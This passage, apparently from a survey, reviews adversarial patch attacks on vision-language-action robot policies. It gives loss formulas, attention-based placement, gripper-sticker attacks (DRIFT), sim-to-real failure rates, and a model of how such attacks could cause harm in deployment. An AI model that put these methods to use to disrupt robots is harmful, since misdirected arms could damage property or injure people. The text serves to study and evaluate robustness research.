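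| Policy | No patch | Random pattern under the object | Optimised pattern under the object | Optimised pattern elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 4.5% | 37.75% | 64.75% | 24% |
| LaWAM | 1% | 7.75% | 58.25% | 19.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 1.5% | 14% | 58.75% | 23.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 3.75% | 12.5% | 50.75% | 24.75% |
| π0 | 7% | 23.75% | 75.75% | 50% |

Moving the patch away from the object lowered the failure rate by 26 to 41 points. On FastWAM, the policy used to make the patch, a random pattern under the object did more harm than the optimised pattern anywhere else. The opposite was true of the other four policies. The search had always placed the patch under an object, so a patch designed for the middle of the table might cause more failures there.

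The patch's position can also determine which part of a task fails. Six LIBERO tasks involve two movable objects. When the same patch lay under the second object, the five policies completed 10 of 300 attempts, and in 253 of the 290 failures the robot had already dealt with the first object. The study reports no comparison with a random pattern for this test, so the sheet itself may have caused some of the failures.

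### Choosing a position from the start of a task

To use this effect, an attacker has to know which part of the scene the robot relies on. In their 2026 study of partial observation, Xiaofei Wang and colleagues get this from the policy's attention. Their attacker sees 10 to 40 camera images before fixing the patch.

The software takes the last of these images and scores each tile in OpenVLA's 16-by-16 grid by the most attention it gets from any word of the instruction:

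score(tile) = max over words of attention(word, tile)

It then slides a three-by-three window of tiles across the grid and puts the patch where the total score is highest. The patch measures 42 by 42 pixels, about 3.5% of the image.

Two losses determine the pattern. One disrupts the link between the instruction's nouns and the scene. For each noun, the software computes a centre of attention, which is an average of the tile positions weighted by attention, with and without the patch:

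noun loss = −Σ (distance between the two centres)²

The sum runs over the nouns and the images. If the patch moves the centre for "bowl" three tiles to the right and four down, that image contributes −25. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues treat this shift as a stand-in for a change in what the policy links the noun to, because attention isn't proof of what caused a movement.

The other loss bends the hand's path. A robot's hand normally moves smoothly, so the software looks for a direction that would force a sharp turn. It draws 100 random directions, extends the observed path in each one and fits a smooth curve r(t) through the points. The curvature at any moment is

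κ = |r′ × r″| / |r′|³

where r′ is the velocity and r″ the acceleration. On a circle, κ is one divided by the radius, so a turn with a 5 cm radius has ten times the curvature of one with a 50 cm radius. The software keeps the direction d with the highest peak curvature and minimises

path loss = −Σ cos(predicted direction, d)

Because d is the same for every image, a successful patch pushes the hand steadily in one direction instead of making it jitter. The total loss is the noun loss plus 12 times the path loss.

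In practice the attacker needs the policy's weights, because both losses require its internal attention or its gradients, although the team calls the attacker "gray-box". Making a patch takes about 50 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, but a run in LIBERO's Spatial suite lasts at most about 37 seconds at six commands per second, so the task would be over before the patch was ready to print. The method suits a robot that repeats the same job, because the attacker can watch one run and attack a later one. In the simulator, though, the team applies each patch to the rest of the run it came from, so the results don't measure how well it would work on a later run.

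### Failure rates with a static patch

The table averages the four LIBERO suites, with OpenVLA as the victim and 1,000 attempts per suite.

| Images seen | UADA | UPA | TMA | Attention-placed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.6% | 34.1% | 33.1% | 58.7% |
| 20 | 42.4% | 42.8% | 42.8% | 72.7% |
| 30 | 58.9% | 55.9% | 55.0% | 81.0% |
| 40 | 56.5% | 55.1% | 54.8% | 80.7% |

The new attack clearly does better when information and time are limited. But every method in the table had only 50 optimisation steps, while the original UADA search took 100,000 and made OpenVLA fail every task. The table therefore doesn't show how strong the attacks can become with more steps.

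The team reports no results for an unpatched robot or a noise patch. It defines its measure as the ordinary failure rate, yet UADA scored only 12% in the Long suite after ten images, and OpenVLA fails about 46% of the time in that suite with no patch. The team may have counted only attempts that succeed without a patch. Its second measure, which also counts delays, requires the completion time of an unpatched run.

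Both losses contribute. After 30 images, the average fell from 81.0% to 64.2% without the noun loss and to 67.0% without the path loss. The team did not report a result without either loss, which would show the effect of an unoptimised patch in the chosen position. That control matters because the tiles that attract the most attention may well show the object the robot needs, in which case the patch would hide it. An earlier search over positions alone made OpenVLA fail 71% of the time with ordinary pictures. In the Goal suite, patches placed by attention did more harm than randomly placed ones, but this could come from hiding the object as well as from the pattern.

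### The trials on a ROKAE arm

Xiaofei Wang and colleagues also tested a printed patch on a ROKAE xMate ER7 Pro arm with a Robotiq gripper, controlled by OpenVLA. A single RealSense camera was pointed down at the scene. The patch was 18 cm wide, so it would take up the same share of the image as in simulation if the camera's view covered about 96 cm of table. A rigid support kept the patch roughly facing the camera, so the viewing angle weakened it very little.

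| Setting | Attempts per condition | No patch | With patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO average, 30 images seen | 4,000 | Not reported | 81.0% |
| Real arm: put a bottle in a pot | 50 | 28% | 88% |
| Real arm: move a toy tiger between bowls | 50 | 42% | 92% |

The failure rate rose by 60 percentage points on one real task and 50 on the other, and chance could account for only about 15 points either way. These results are better evidence than the UR10e trials because the team also reports how often the robot failed without a patch.

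The experiment had no control patch, and a blank 18 cm board in the same place might also have disrupted the robot. The paper leaves out how many images the attacker saw for the real tasks, whether the team fine-tuned OpenVLA for this arm, and whether all 50 attempts used the same patch. The real and simulated rates look similar, but they come from different tasks and probably from different versions of the policy.

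### DRIFT, a patch on the gripper

Tae and Lee avoid the problem of a patch leaving the view by pasting it over the gripper in the wrist camera's image. Their white-box attack, DRIFT, maximises the change in v, the first of the ten corrections with which π0 and π0.5 refine a movement:

DRIFT loss = E[ ‖v(noise, patched image) − v(noise, original image)‖² ]

The search starts from a plain grey square and updates it 500 times, using 696 wrist-camera images from LIBERO's Spatial suite. Tae and Lee then used each patch unchanged in all four suites. They report the share of normally successful attempts that each patch caused to fail, and the table converts these shares to failure rates.

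| Patch in the wrist view | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 2.8% |
| Random noise | 8.4% | 9.0% |
| UADA | 17.3% | 32.4% |
| EDPA | 28.8% | 4.3% |
| DRIFT | 99.8% | 99.3% |

The patches were 32 pixels wide for π0, about 2% of the wrist image, and 64 pixels wide for π0.5, about 8%. EDPA used the larger size on both. Random noise had little effect, so the pattern accounts for about 90 percentage points of DRIFT's failure rate on each policy.

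Although patches made on its public ancestor had little effect on π0.5, an attacker with π0.5's own weights could make it fail almost every time. Even UADA sometimes succeeded. Its average in the Spatial suite combines very different results from three patches, which implies that one patch made most attempts fail and the other two had almost no effect.

The patches are also specific to one set of weights. A 64-pixel patch made on π0.5 caused π0 to fail about 28% of the time, and patches made on π0 harmed π0.5 even less. A company that fine-tunes π0.5 privately would therefore be safer than one that runs the published version, although Tae and Lee did not measure how much fine-tuning would stop DRIFT.

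### Why the first correction is enough

On π0, a patch that disrupted only the first correction unexpectedly did more harm than patches that disrupted several. Attacking the first correction caused a 99.8% failure rate, compared with about 78% for the first three and about 81% for the first five.

Tae and Lee attribute this to conflicting gradients. The change to the patch that would most disrupt the first correction partly opposes the change that would most disrupt the last, with a cosine similarity of about −0.35. When the software adds the gradients together, some of them cancel. The share that survives is

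R = ‖Σ gₖ‖ / Σ ‖gₖ‖

where gₖ is the gradient for correction k. R is 1 when all the gradients point the same way, and it fell to 0.45 when the attack covered all ten corrections.

A further test used PCGrad, a method that removes the part of each gradient that opposes another. With PCGrad, the share of normally successful attempts that the attack spoiled rose from 77% to 100% with five corrections, but only from 15% to 31% with ten. So conflict between gradients explains part of the weakness. It explains the three-correction attack less clearly, because R was still 0.94 there and the results varied widely between random seeds.

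Attacking any one of the first six corrections spoiled nearly every attempt, while attacking one of the last four did almost nothing. Attacking the first takes the least computation because the software doesn't have to compute any earlier ones.

### How the patched robot fails

The failures follow a pattern that Tae and Lee call a "phantom grasp", in which the robot closes its gripper before reaching the object and so can't pick it up, even if the rest of its movement is reasonable. In five Spatial tasks, the robot closed its gripper after about four control steps on average with the patch, compared with 46 without it. The arm kept moving, but its closest approach to the object averaged 18.6 cm.

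The patch also drew the model's attention away from the scene. In one task, the patch's area received 1.7% of the attention from the word "bowl" in a normal run and 28% to 33% in a patched one. This shift is consistent with the failure to approach the bowl, but the figures come from only three early steps of that task.

### Whether a real sticker would do the same

Tae and Lee tested DRIFT only in simulation. They estimate that the smaller patch would be 2 to 3 cm wide on a real gripper. A sticker there would have some advantage over a sheet on the table because its distance and angle to the wrist camera would hardly change.

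But the software pastes the patch at the same pixels every time, on top of whatever is there. On a real gripper, the fingers open and close, and a held object could cover the sticker. The main camera might also see the sticker, whereas the simulated attack adds no patch to that camera's view. The method also makes none of the random changes in size, angle or brightness that help a patch keep working once printed.

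Two of the paper's tests suggest that such losses could matter. When Tae and Lee limited how far each pixel could depart from grey, patches limited to 10% of the full range still spoiled 97% of normally successful attempts, but those limited to 5% spoiled at most 8%. A printer that halved the pattern's contrast could therefore make a faint patch ineffective, though a vivid one could lose more contrast before failing. JPEG compression at a quality of about 50 nearly stopped DRIFT in three suites. When the attacker planned for the compression, the share of spoiled attempts rose only from 2% to 28.7%. JPEG at a quality of 60 lowered the average failure rate caused by the static patch only from 81.0% to 79.2%. DRIFT may rely more on fine detail, but the studies used different policies and patch sizes.

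### What a moving camera changes

With one fixed camera, an attacker can prepare a sheet for a single distance and angle. A wrist camera sees the same sheet from many angles and may see it only briefly. In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) studied this with a policy that had only a wrist camera. The policy was a small image network trained to reach a soup can, not a VLA.

One simulation experiment compared a flat patch with a textured three-dimensional object, using 500 attempts per setting. When the camera looked from almost directly above, 77% of attempts failed with the patch and 79% with the object. At angles of 70 to 90 degrees, where a flat sheet looks like a thin strip, the failure rates were 44.2% with the patch and 56.6% with the object.

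Keeping the object in view mattered even more. A texture that pushed the robot's movements away from normal caused a failure rate of only 15.2%, because the policy recovered once the object left the image. A texture that drew the hand towards the object caused a failure rate of 81.8%, because the object stayed in view as the hand approached. An attacker who can't reach the gripper can therefore get some of the same benefit by drawing the robot towards the patch.

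Lee and colleagues also put textured cubes and cylinders in front of a real Fetch robot. In four sets of 30 trials, the robot failed to reach its target 60% to 77% of the time. When other items hid 40% to 70% of the textured object, it still failed 50% to 57% of the time. They report no control trials with a plain object.

### Whether more cameras protect a robot

Xu and colleagues suggest that a second camera may be one reason EDPA did less harm to OpenVLA-OFT and π0 than to OpenVLA, but they caution that the policies also differ in other ways.

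Liu and colleagues ran π0.5 in the Object suite with their simulated tablecloth, changing only whether they showed the adversarial pattern to one camera, both or neither. Each condition had 100 attempts from matching starting positions.

| Cameras that saw the pattern | Task failure rate |
|---|---|
| Neither (plain cloth) | 2% |
| Main camera only | 12% |
| Wrist camera only | 25% |
| Both | 66% |

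A clean second view helped the robot. Having the pattern in both camera views raised the failure rate by 64 percentage points, nearly twice the 33-point sum of its effects in each view alone. In 38 attempts, the robot succeeded with the pattern in either view alone but failed when it was in both.

The wrist view may have been more vulnerable than the main view only because the cloth filled about three times as much of it. Each view's share of the effect can also shift during a task. On OpenVLA-OFT, Liu and colleagues measured how much each view contributed to the change in the robot's next movements. The wrist camera's share was 85% at step 10 but only 40% at step 50, though these averages cover just four tasks.

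Extra cameras offer less protection when all of them can see the attack. Lee and colleagues' policy failed 78.9% of the time with a stereo pair of cameras and 81.1% with a single camera. A textured ball also did more harm to π0 and RDT with three cameras than with one. Liu and colleagues tried their cloth on X-VLA, a policy controlling a simulated two-armed robot with three cameras. In a bottle-adjusting task, the policy failed 14.8% of the time with no cloth, 46.9% with a plain cloth and 85.9% with the adversarial one. With two randomly patterned cloths, it failed 45.3% and 53.9% of the time, so about half of the total increase came from having any cloth on the table.

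A clean view from a second camera does not always prevent failure. DRIFT altered only the wrist image, yet π0 and π0.5 failed almost every time even though their main camera showed the scene as normal. The cloth was developed using another policy's weights and DRIFT using the victim's own, which probably explains why a second camera helped against the cloth but not against DRIFT.

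## How well simulated failure rates predict real ones

At least six studies report how often an adversarial patch or object makes a vision-language-action model fail, both in a simulator and on a real arm. In the first study, the real failure rate was less than half the simulated one. In some of the others, it was higher.

*Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the larger trials on a physical robot arm. The patch attracts the attention that OpenVLA relies on to choose its movements, and it caused 100% failure in every suite of the simulated LIBERO benchmark. The team printed patches between 5 and 20 cm wide and showed them to a PiPER arm, with 100 attempts per condition and varied object positions, camera viewpoints and distances. The arm failed in 77% of attempts, and in 35% after the team retrained the policy's image encoder to resist such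 patches.

*PASA-KV* (2026) describes a test in which the policy FastWAM controlled a real Piper arm, but software pasted the patch into the live images from the arm's main camera. With the patch, the robot failed all ten attempts at each of the three tasks it could sometimes complete without one.

The ranges in the table's last column are 95% confidence intervals, calculated by assuming that every attempt is independent. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

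| Study | Patch made on | Simulated victim | Simulated failure | Control patch in simulation | Real arm | Real attempts | Real failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | OpenVLA | OpenVLA | 100% | 28.3% | UR10e | 100 | 43% (33–53%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | OpenVLA | OpenVLA | 100% | 35.8–75.6%, by suite | PiPER | 100 | 77% (68–85%) |
| Wang, Xu and Li | OpenVLA | OpenVLA | About 95% | – | WidowX AI | 20 | 75% (51–91%) |
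| Xiaofei Wang and colleagues | OpenVLA | OpenVLA | 81.0% | – | ROKAE | 50 per task | 88% (76–95%) and 92% (81–98%) |
| Lu and colleagues | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | 38.5–94.25% | – | Unnamed | 9 | 100% (66–100%) |
| Yang and colleagues (ball) | π0 and RDT | π0 and RDT | 63.2% and 72.8% | – | Aloha | Not reported | 71.6% and 82.4% |
| *Hidden in Plain Sight* | OpenVLA | OpenVLA | 86.0% | 39.5% | Franka | Not reported | Not reported |
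| *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* | – | π0 | 46.1% | 19.4% | PiPER | 400 | 79.7% (75–84%) |
| *PASA-KV* (pasted patch) | FastWAM | FastWAM | 64% | 37.75% | Piper | 30 | 100% (88–100%) |

Each of the last two rows compares two different experiments, because the simulated figure comes from another team that tested the same kind of attack. Xu and colleagues measured the 46.1%, and *One Patch, Many Policies* reports the 64%, measured with the patch on a sheet under an object.

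### Too few pairs for a correlation

Four teams tested OpenVLA both in simulation and on a real arm (the UR10e, PiPER, WidowX AI or ROKAE). With the two ROKAE tasks averaged, the correlation between simulated and real failure rates across the four teams is −0.70. Taken literally, this would mean that patches that work better in simulation tend to work worse on a real arm.

Four pairs are too few to support that conclusion or the opposite one. The 95% interval for the true correlation runs from −0.99 to +0.80. At this sample size, a correlation would be statistically significant only if it were above +0.95 or below −0.95.

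The simulated rates also hardly distinguish one attack from another, since three of the four are about 95% or higher. Patches with simulated rates of 30% or 50% would be just as useful for testing a simulator's predictions, but researchers have little reason to print a patch that did poorly in simulation.

The arms, tasks, cameras, print sizes and attacks also differ between the pairs. The UR10e's low rate may be due to an early attack, a small print or easy tasks, and one trial per arm is too few to tell which. The patch in the WidowX trial may not have been printed.

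### How uncertain the real rates are

Even for a single arm, the real rates are less certain than they look. If the UR10e attempts were independent, 43 failures in 100 would be compatible with a true rate between about 33% and 53%. For the nine failures in nine attempts that Lu and colleagues report, the lower limit L comes from

L⁹ = 0.025

which gives about 66%. A robot with a true failure rate of 66% would fail nine times in a row about once in 40 such trials.

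But attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If a trial has n attempts, with m at each task, the number of independent attempts that would give the same information is roughly

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where ρ measures how alike attempts at one task are, from 0 for independent attempts to 1 for identical outcomes.

LIBERO results give a rough value for ρ. Lu and colleagues report that unpatched OpenVLA has an average success rate of 53.7% in the Long suite, with a standard deviation of 18.6 percentage points. If that is the spread between tasks, ρ is about 0.186² / (0.537 × 0.463), or 0.14. If the UR10e's four tasks varied as much and had 25 attempts each, the 100 attempts would give as much information as about 23 independent ones, and the range would widen to roughly 23% to 65%.

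In the worst case for the nine-attempt trial, all three repetitions of each task would have the same outcome. The team would then have only three independent observations, and the lower limit would fall from 66% to 29%.

The wider ranges matter when predicting results for other tasks. For the same tasks in the same proportions, the original ranges are about right, unless the attempts shared something else that affected their results, such as lighting that stayed the same all day.

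Patches made with the same method can also vary, as Tae and Lee's three UADA patches for π0.5 did. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* accounts for this in simulation by averaging results over five patches made with different random seeds. A real trial with one printed patch cannot measure this variation, however many attempts it includes.

More attempts don't make up for a missing control. Another 10,000 attempts on the UR10e would narrow the range around 43% but still not show how many of the failures the pattern caused. A control would also add its own uncertainty. If a printed noise patch had made the ROKAE arm fail 25 of 50 attempts at the bottle task, the pattern's estimated effect would be 38 percentage points, give or take about 17.

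### Covering the view and attacking the model

Simulated experiments with controls show how much this could matter. The table separates the effect of covering the view from that of the pattern for ten combinations of attack and policy. "Share due to covering" is the part of the added failure that also occurs with the control. The last column considers only the attempts that would succeed with the control in view, and gives the share of them that the pattern spoils:

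share spoiled = 1 − (success rate with attack / success rate with control)

| Attack | Victim | No patch | Control | Attack | Share due to covering | Share spoiled by the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UADA | OpenVLA | 23.5% | 28.3% | 100% | 6% | 100% |
| DURA, query-only | OpenVLA | 23.5% | 39.5% | 86.0% | 26% | 77% |
| DURA, query-only | π0-FAST | 14.5% | 20.8% | 100% | 7% | 100% |
| Ancestor attack | OpenVLA | 31.3% | 51.0% | 66.8% | 56% | 32% |
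| Ancestor attack | UniVLA | 6.9% | 32.5% | 54.1% | 54% | 32% |
| Sheet under object | FastWAM | 4.5% | 37.75% | 64.75% | 55% | 43% |
| Sheet under object | LaWAM | 1% | 7.75% | 58.25% | 12% | 55% |
| Sheet under object | Cosmos Policy | 1.5% | 14% | 58.75% | 22% | 52% |
| Sheet under object | OpenVLA-OFT | 3.75% | 12.5% | 50.75% | 19% | 44% |
| Sheet under object | π0 | 7% | 23.75% | 75.75% | 24% | 68% |

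Covering part of the scene accounts for between 6% and 56% of the added failures. In the ancestor attack on OpenVLA, a random patch produces 19.8 of the 35.6 percentage points added to the failure rate. In DURA's query-only test on the same policy, an ordinary picture produces 16 of the 62.5 added points.

Placement probably explains much of this spread, since a randomly placed patch sometimes hides an object. Zhang and colleagues also placed their patches at random, and even unoptimised patches made OpenVLA fail between 35.8% and 75.6% of the time, depending on the suite. In the suite with the 75.6% rate, optimised patches raised the failure rate by only 24.4 percentage points.

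A random control sheet can cause as many failures as an optimised one. In the Spatial suite, a random sheet under the object made FastWAM fail 45% of the time, while one of the two optimised sheets in *One Patch, Many Policies* made it fail 42% of the time. That optimised sheet's overall advantage over the random one came from the other three suites.

The last column gives the share of attempts spoiled among those that would have succeeded with noise, since a patch cannot spoil an attempt that would have failed anyway. By this measure, the ancestor attack on OpenVLA was about as strong in the Long suite (39%) as in Spatial (41%).

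These shares suggest roughly how much covering could have contributed to failures in the real trials. If covering caused between 6% and 56% of the 60-point increase in the ROKAE arm's failure rate at the bottle task, the pattern caused between 26 and 56 points. Even 26 points would be a substantial effect, but covering's true share could fall outside the simulated range because the real scene differs from all ten simulated ones.

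### How the baseline changes the comparison

Measuring the share of successes lost also changes the result for the textured ball. Yang and colleagues report a transfer rate of about 82%, which compares drops in success in percentage points, but the real robot succeeded less often to begin with and so had fewer successes to lose.

The table compares the five tasks that the team ran in both settings.

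| Policy and setting | Success without ball | Success with ball | Points lost | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDT, simulated | 58.0% | 26.6% | 31.4 | 54% |
| RDT, real | 43.2% | 17.6% | 25.6 | 59% |
| π0, simulated | 75.8% | 37.2% | 38.6 | 51% |
| π0, real | 60.2% | 28.4% | 31.8 | 53% |

The ball lowered the success rate by fewer percentage points on the real robot than in simulation, but it eliminated a slightly larger share of the robot's successes. A transfer rate of 82% may therefore only mean that the real tasks were harder. It does not show that printing and filming removed 18% of the attack's strength.

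A simulated rate can predict a real one well on one of these scales and badly on the other.

### Whether simulators predict ordinary performance

If a simulator cannot predict how a policy performs without a patch, there is little reason to trust its predictions of how the policy performs with one. In 2024, Xuanlin Li and colleagues introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated environments built to copy particular real robot set-ups. They matched the simulated arm's response to commands with the real arm's and used photographs as backgrounds. Policies that did better in these environments also tended to do better on the real robots.

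Kaifeng Zhang and colleagues (2025) later extended this to softer objects in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*. They reconstructed objects such as plush toys and ropes from real video and again found a strong correlation between simulated and real performance.

Both results concern simulators that copy a particular real scene. LIBERO was not built to copy any of the real set-ups in the patch trials, so the results do not directly support using its failure rates to predict those trials. Both results also concern images without patches. A simulator could rank policies correctly on ordinary tasks without reproducing how a printer and camera change a patch, because those tasks depend much less on the exact colours of a small area.

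The ball experiment provides ten more pairs of simulated and real success rates, measured without an attack on five tasks and two policies. The real rates were 12 to 18 points lower than the simulated ones, and the correlation between the two is 0.999, which is suspiciously high. If each task had 100 real attempts, chance alone would typically shift each real rate by about 5 points, but the rates are less than 1 point from a straight line. Like the team's transfer rates, these figures are weak evidence for the simulator until the number of real attempts is known.

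LIBERO scores are also a poor guide to how a policy copes with harmless changes. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varied conditions such as the camera angle, the robot's starting position, the lighting and the layout. Success rates fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes, and changes to the camera angle and starting position were among the most damaging. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changed the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings, and policies that had scored above 90% fell to zero.

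Yang and colleagues found a similar weakness in another simulator. With no ball in view, switching from the easy setting to the cluttered "hard" one raised RDT's average failure rate by about 26 percentage points and π0's by 41, roughly as much as the ball did in the easy setting. π0's success rate at placing a burger and fries fell from 78% to 6%.

A policy this sensitive to visual changes may fail when a patch is in view just because the scene no longer looks like its training data. This helps explain why noise and ordinary pictures can cause so many failures.

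Clutter and an attack together can be worse than either alone. The ball spoiled 54% of RDT's successes and 52% of π0's in the easy setting, but about 95% of each model's successes in the hard setting. A test in a tidy simulated scene could therefore understate the effect in real workplaces, which are often cluttered.

### Errors in both directions

A simulated attack can be stronger than its printed version because printing and filming don't degrade it. The attacker may also have training images from the same simulator used for the test. The UR10e result is consistent with this, as is the fall from 100% to 77% on the PiPER. The success rate of the knife attack by Huang and colleagues also fell by about half on a real arm.

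The arm itself seems less likely to have weakened the patch's effect. *PASA-KV* pasted its patch directly into the camera images, which bypassed the printer and lens but not the real arm's slack and smoothing, and the arm still failed all 30 attempts. The conditions favoured the attacker, who had made the patch for this policy and kept it at the same pixels in every image. But the result shows that a real arm does not always absorb the errors. If the UR10e does not absorb them either, its lower failure rate probably came from the printed image, the policy or the tasks.

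Simulated failure rates can also be lower than real ones. An attacker who knows the real scene can make a larger print, choose its position and train the patch on photographs taken under the same lights. A simulated test with a fixed 5% patch in a harmless corner includes none of these advantages. Placement matters especially, as the tests with a sheet under the object showed.

With patches made by Xu and colleagues' attack, π0 failed more often on the real PiPER arm than in the LIBERO simulation. Part of that gap comes from the harder real tasks, since the arm failed 32% of its attempts even without a patch. But the patches also spoiled a larger share of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, about 70% on the PiPER compared with 37% in LIBERO.

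In the other result, from *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, the attack redirected a real arm about as often as a simulated one. Without the patch, the policy picked up the correct object in all 15 attempts, so ordinary failures cannot explain the redirections. But with only 15 attempts, the true redirection rate on the real arm could be anywhere from about 27% to 79%.

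Published real-world failure rates are probably higher than a typical patch would cause, because a team whose printed patch has no effect may try another size or position, or leave the trial out of the paper. *One Patch, Many Policies*, for example, states in its main text that both of its printed patches disrupted a real robot, but gives no failure rate there. The published rates may therefore be more accurate for an attacker who has time to keep trying until a patch works than for one in a hurry.

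### A test that could settle the question

A better test would use one real table and a simulated copy of it, built the same way as SIMPLER's environments. The same policy weights would control both arms. Before adding a patch, researchers would check that the real and simulated results agree.

A study could test how well simulated failure rates predict real ones by making about 20 patches, including some that do badly in simulation, and publishing their simulated failure rates before printing any. Twenty patches would be enough for a useful estimate. If the measured correlation between simulated and real failure rates were 0.8, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.55 to 0.92.

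The real trial could have four conditions:

| Condition | Attempts | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 200 | Ordinary failures |
| Five printed noise patches | 40 each | Covering the view |
| Twenty printed adversarial patches | 40 each | Covering plus the pattern |
| Five of those patches pasted into the live camera images | 40 each | The pattern without printing and filming |

Every condition would use the same set of starting arrangements, in random order, with the prints in the same positions. Someone who cannot see which patch is in use would judge whether each attempt succeeded. At two minutes per attempt, the 1,400 attempts would take about 47 hours of robot time.

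With these numbers, the team could detect a difference of about 24 points between a single patch and the noise patches. Detecting a smaller difference would require more attempts, but comparing all 20 patches would still show whether attacks that are stronger in simulation tend to be stronger on the real arm.

The pasted patches would help explain any loss of effectiveness on the real arm. If they worked but the printed ones did not, printing and filming would be the main cause. If the pasted patches also failed, the difference would have to come from the scene, the camera's view of it or the way the arm moves. Repeating the trial with a second arm and a policy from another family would show whether the relationship between simulated and real failure rates holds beyond one laboratory's setup.

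## From a failed task to harm in deployment

A robot that fails to put a carrot on a plate usually hurts nobody. Before a printed patch can injure someone or damage something, five conditions have to hold:

- Access: the attacker has a policy related to the victim's, or can query the victim itself.
- Placement: the patch gets into the camera's view and stays there.
- Error: the patch makes the policy do something wrong that it would otherwise have done right.
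- Danger: the mistake can cause harm, unlike a mere stop or a missed grasp.
- No safeguard: nothing independent of the policy, such as a fence or a force limit, intervenes.

Patch studies measure errors in detail but say much less about danger and safeguards.

### A calculation with assumed numbers

The chance that one attempted attack causes harm during one run of a task is

P(harm) = access × placement × error × danger × no safeguard

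Each factor is a probability that assumes the earlier conditions have been met. The table applies the formula to two imaginary robots. The inputs are assumed values that show how the result changes with them, not estimates for a real site.

| Factor | Private policy, fenced factory cell | Public policy, open workbench |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 5% | 90% |
| Placement | 10% | 50% |
| Error | 30% | 50% |
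| Danger | 10% | 10% |
| No safeguard | 1% | 30% |
| Harm | 0.00015% (1 in 670,000) | 0.7% (1 in 150) |

The two results differ by a factor of 4,500. Safeguards account for a factor of 30, access for 18, placement for 5, and the error rate for less than 2. Going from the lowest failure rate on real arms (43%) to the highest (100%) would change the result by a factor of only 2.3.

An attacker who only wants to halt production doesn't need the last two conditions to hold. Under the same assumptions, the chance of spoiling a run is 22.5% at the workbench and 0.15% in the factory cell, where it is a thousand times the chance of injury.

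A patch can also stay in place for many runs. If q is the chance of a harmful error in each run (error × danger × no safeguard), the chance of harm over n runs is

access × placement × [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ]

At the workbench q is 1.5%, so the chance of harm is about 3% if someone removes the patch after five runs and 35% if it stays for a hundred. This calculation treats the runs as independent, but a patched robot might stall harmlessly in the same way every time. An operator is likely to investigate a robot that suddenly fails at everything, so a patch that causes only occasional errors could stay up longer.

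### Conditions that depend on each other

Multiplying average values gives the wrong answer when the same circumstances affect several factors. Suppose one would-be attacker in ten works at the site, has a copy of the policy and can put up a patch. The other nine each have a 5% chance of getting the policy and a 10% chance of placing a patch. The averages across all ten are 14.5% and 19%, which multiply to 2.8%. But the chance that an attacker can do both is 10.5%, nearly four times as high, because the insider can do both.

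The error rate also depends on the attacker's access to the model. π0.5 failed almost every time with a gripper patch made from its own weights, but patches made on the public model it was derived from had little effect. A larger print tends to cause more errors but is harder to place without anyone noticing. Anyone working near the ROKAE arm would almost certainly have noticed the print that Xiaofei Wang and colleagues mounted in front of its camera.

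Safeguards may stop the most alarming errors most reliably, since a speed monitor is most likely to catch a violent swing. But a safeguard that relies on the same camera and neural network as the policy could fail because of the same patch, whereas a light curtain, which stops the robot when something breaks a beam, does not use camera images.

### Why task failure is a poor measure of harm

Wang and colleagues designed one attack to cause large, wrong movements and another to make the arm barely move, yet both caused 100% failure in LIBERO. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a printed patch made a Franka arm stay still, which would also count as a failure.

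Attacks can rank differently on Wang and colleagues' second measure, the deviation of the commands, than on failure rate. UPA disturbed the position commands more than the plain UMA baseline did (14.5% against 11.4%) but caused fewer failures (89.7% against 99.5%).

Command deviation is still an imperfect guide to danger. Suppose the correct command on one axis is 1, full speed to the right, and the patch changes it to 0. The arm stops, and the error is 1 out of a possible 2, or 50%. If the correct command is 0 and the patch changes it to 0.5, the arm lurches sideways when it should have stayed still, but the error is 0.5 out of a possible 1, which is also 50%.

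The textured ball provides further evidence that failures and deviations can come apart. Yang and colleagues removed parts of the ball's loss and measured both the added failures and how far the hand strayed from its normal path. These are the results in the easy simulated setting:

| Version of the attack | Failures added, RDT | Path deviation, RDT | Failures added, π0 | Path deviation, π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
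| Complete | 32.3 points | 0.19 | 39.9 points | 0.24 |
| Without the failure term | 18.6 points | 0.18 | 22.4 points | 0.22 |
| Failure term only | 14.8 points | 0.08 | 18.7 points | 0.10 |

Without the failure term, the ball caused far fewer failures, but the hand strayed almost as far off course. With only the failure term, the ball caused nearly as many failures as the version without that term, and less than half the deviation. The hand also strayed in attempts that partly succeeded, and a failure rate doesn't measure any danger in an attempt that ends in success.

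### Studies that count dangerous events

Some researchers count dangerous events directly, though mostly without patches. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put one hazardous object into a LIBERO scene, at a spot where the arm was likely to hit or grab it. If nothing unsafe happened, the software moved the object closer to the arm's path and tried again, up to ten times. The original task always remained possible.

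They counted three kinds of event: a single unsafe moment, an unsafe act that the robot repeats too often, and two events that are dangerous in a particular order. The hazards were damage to property, misuse of dangerous items, damage to the robot and harm to the surroundings. The chosen unsafe event occurred in a share of attempts that ranged from 64.9% for OpenVLA to 95.5% for π0.5.

π0.5, which resisted most transferred patches, had the highest rate of unsafe events. A more capable policy gets further with its task, which gives it more chances to hit something. In most unsafe attempts, the robot was completing its task or at least handling the right objects, and few occurred because the policy had broken down. The study also suggests that someone who wants to cause an accident may need only a badly placed object. But the study searched for the worst position in a simulator, so its rates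 don't indicate how often accidents would happen by chance.

Wu and colleagues attacked policies by editing their instructions, optimising separately for failures, delays and broken safety constraints. The edits lengthened the sequence of actions by 55% and raised constraint violations by 33% on average. Some edits made the robot act more safely or efficiently, which is another reason not to infer danger from a change in behaviour alone.

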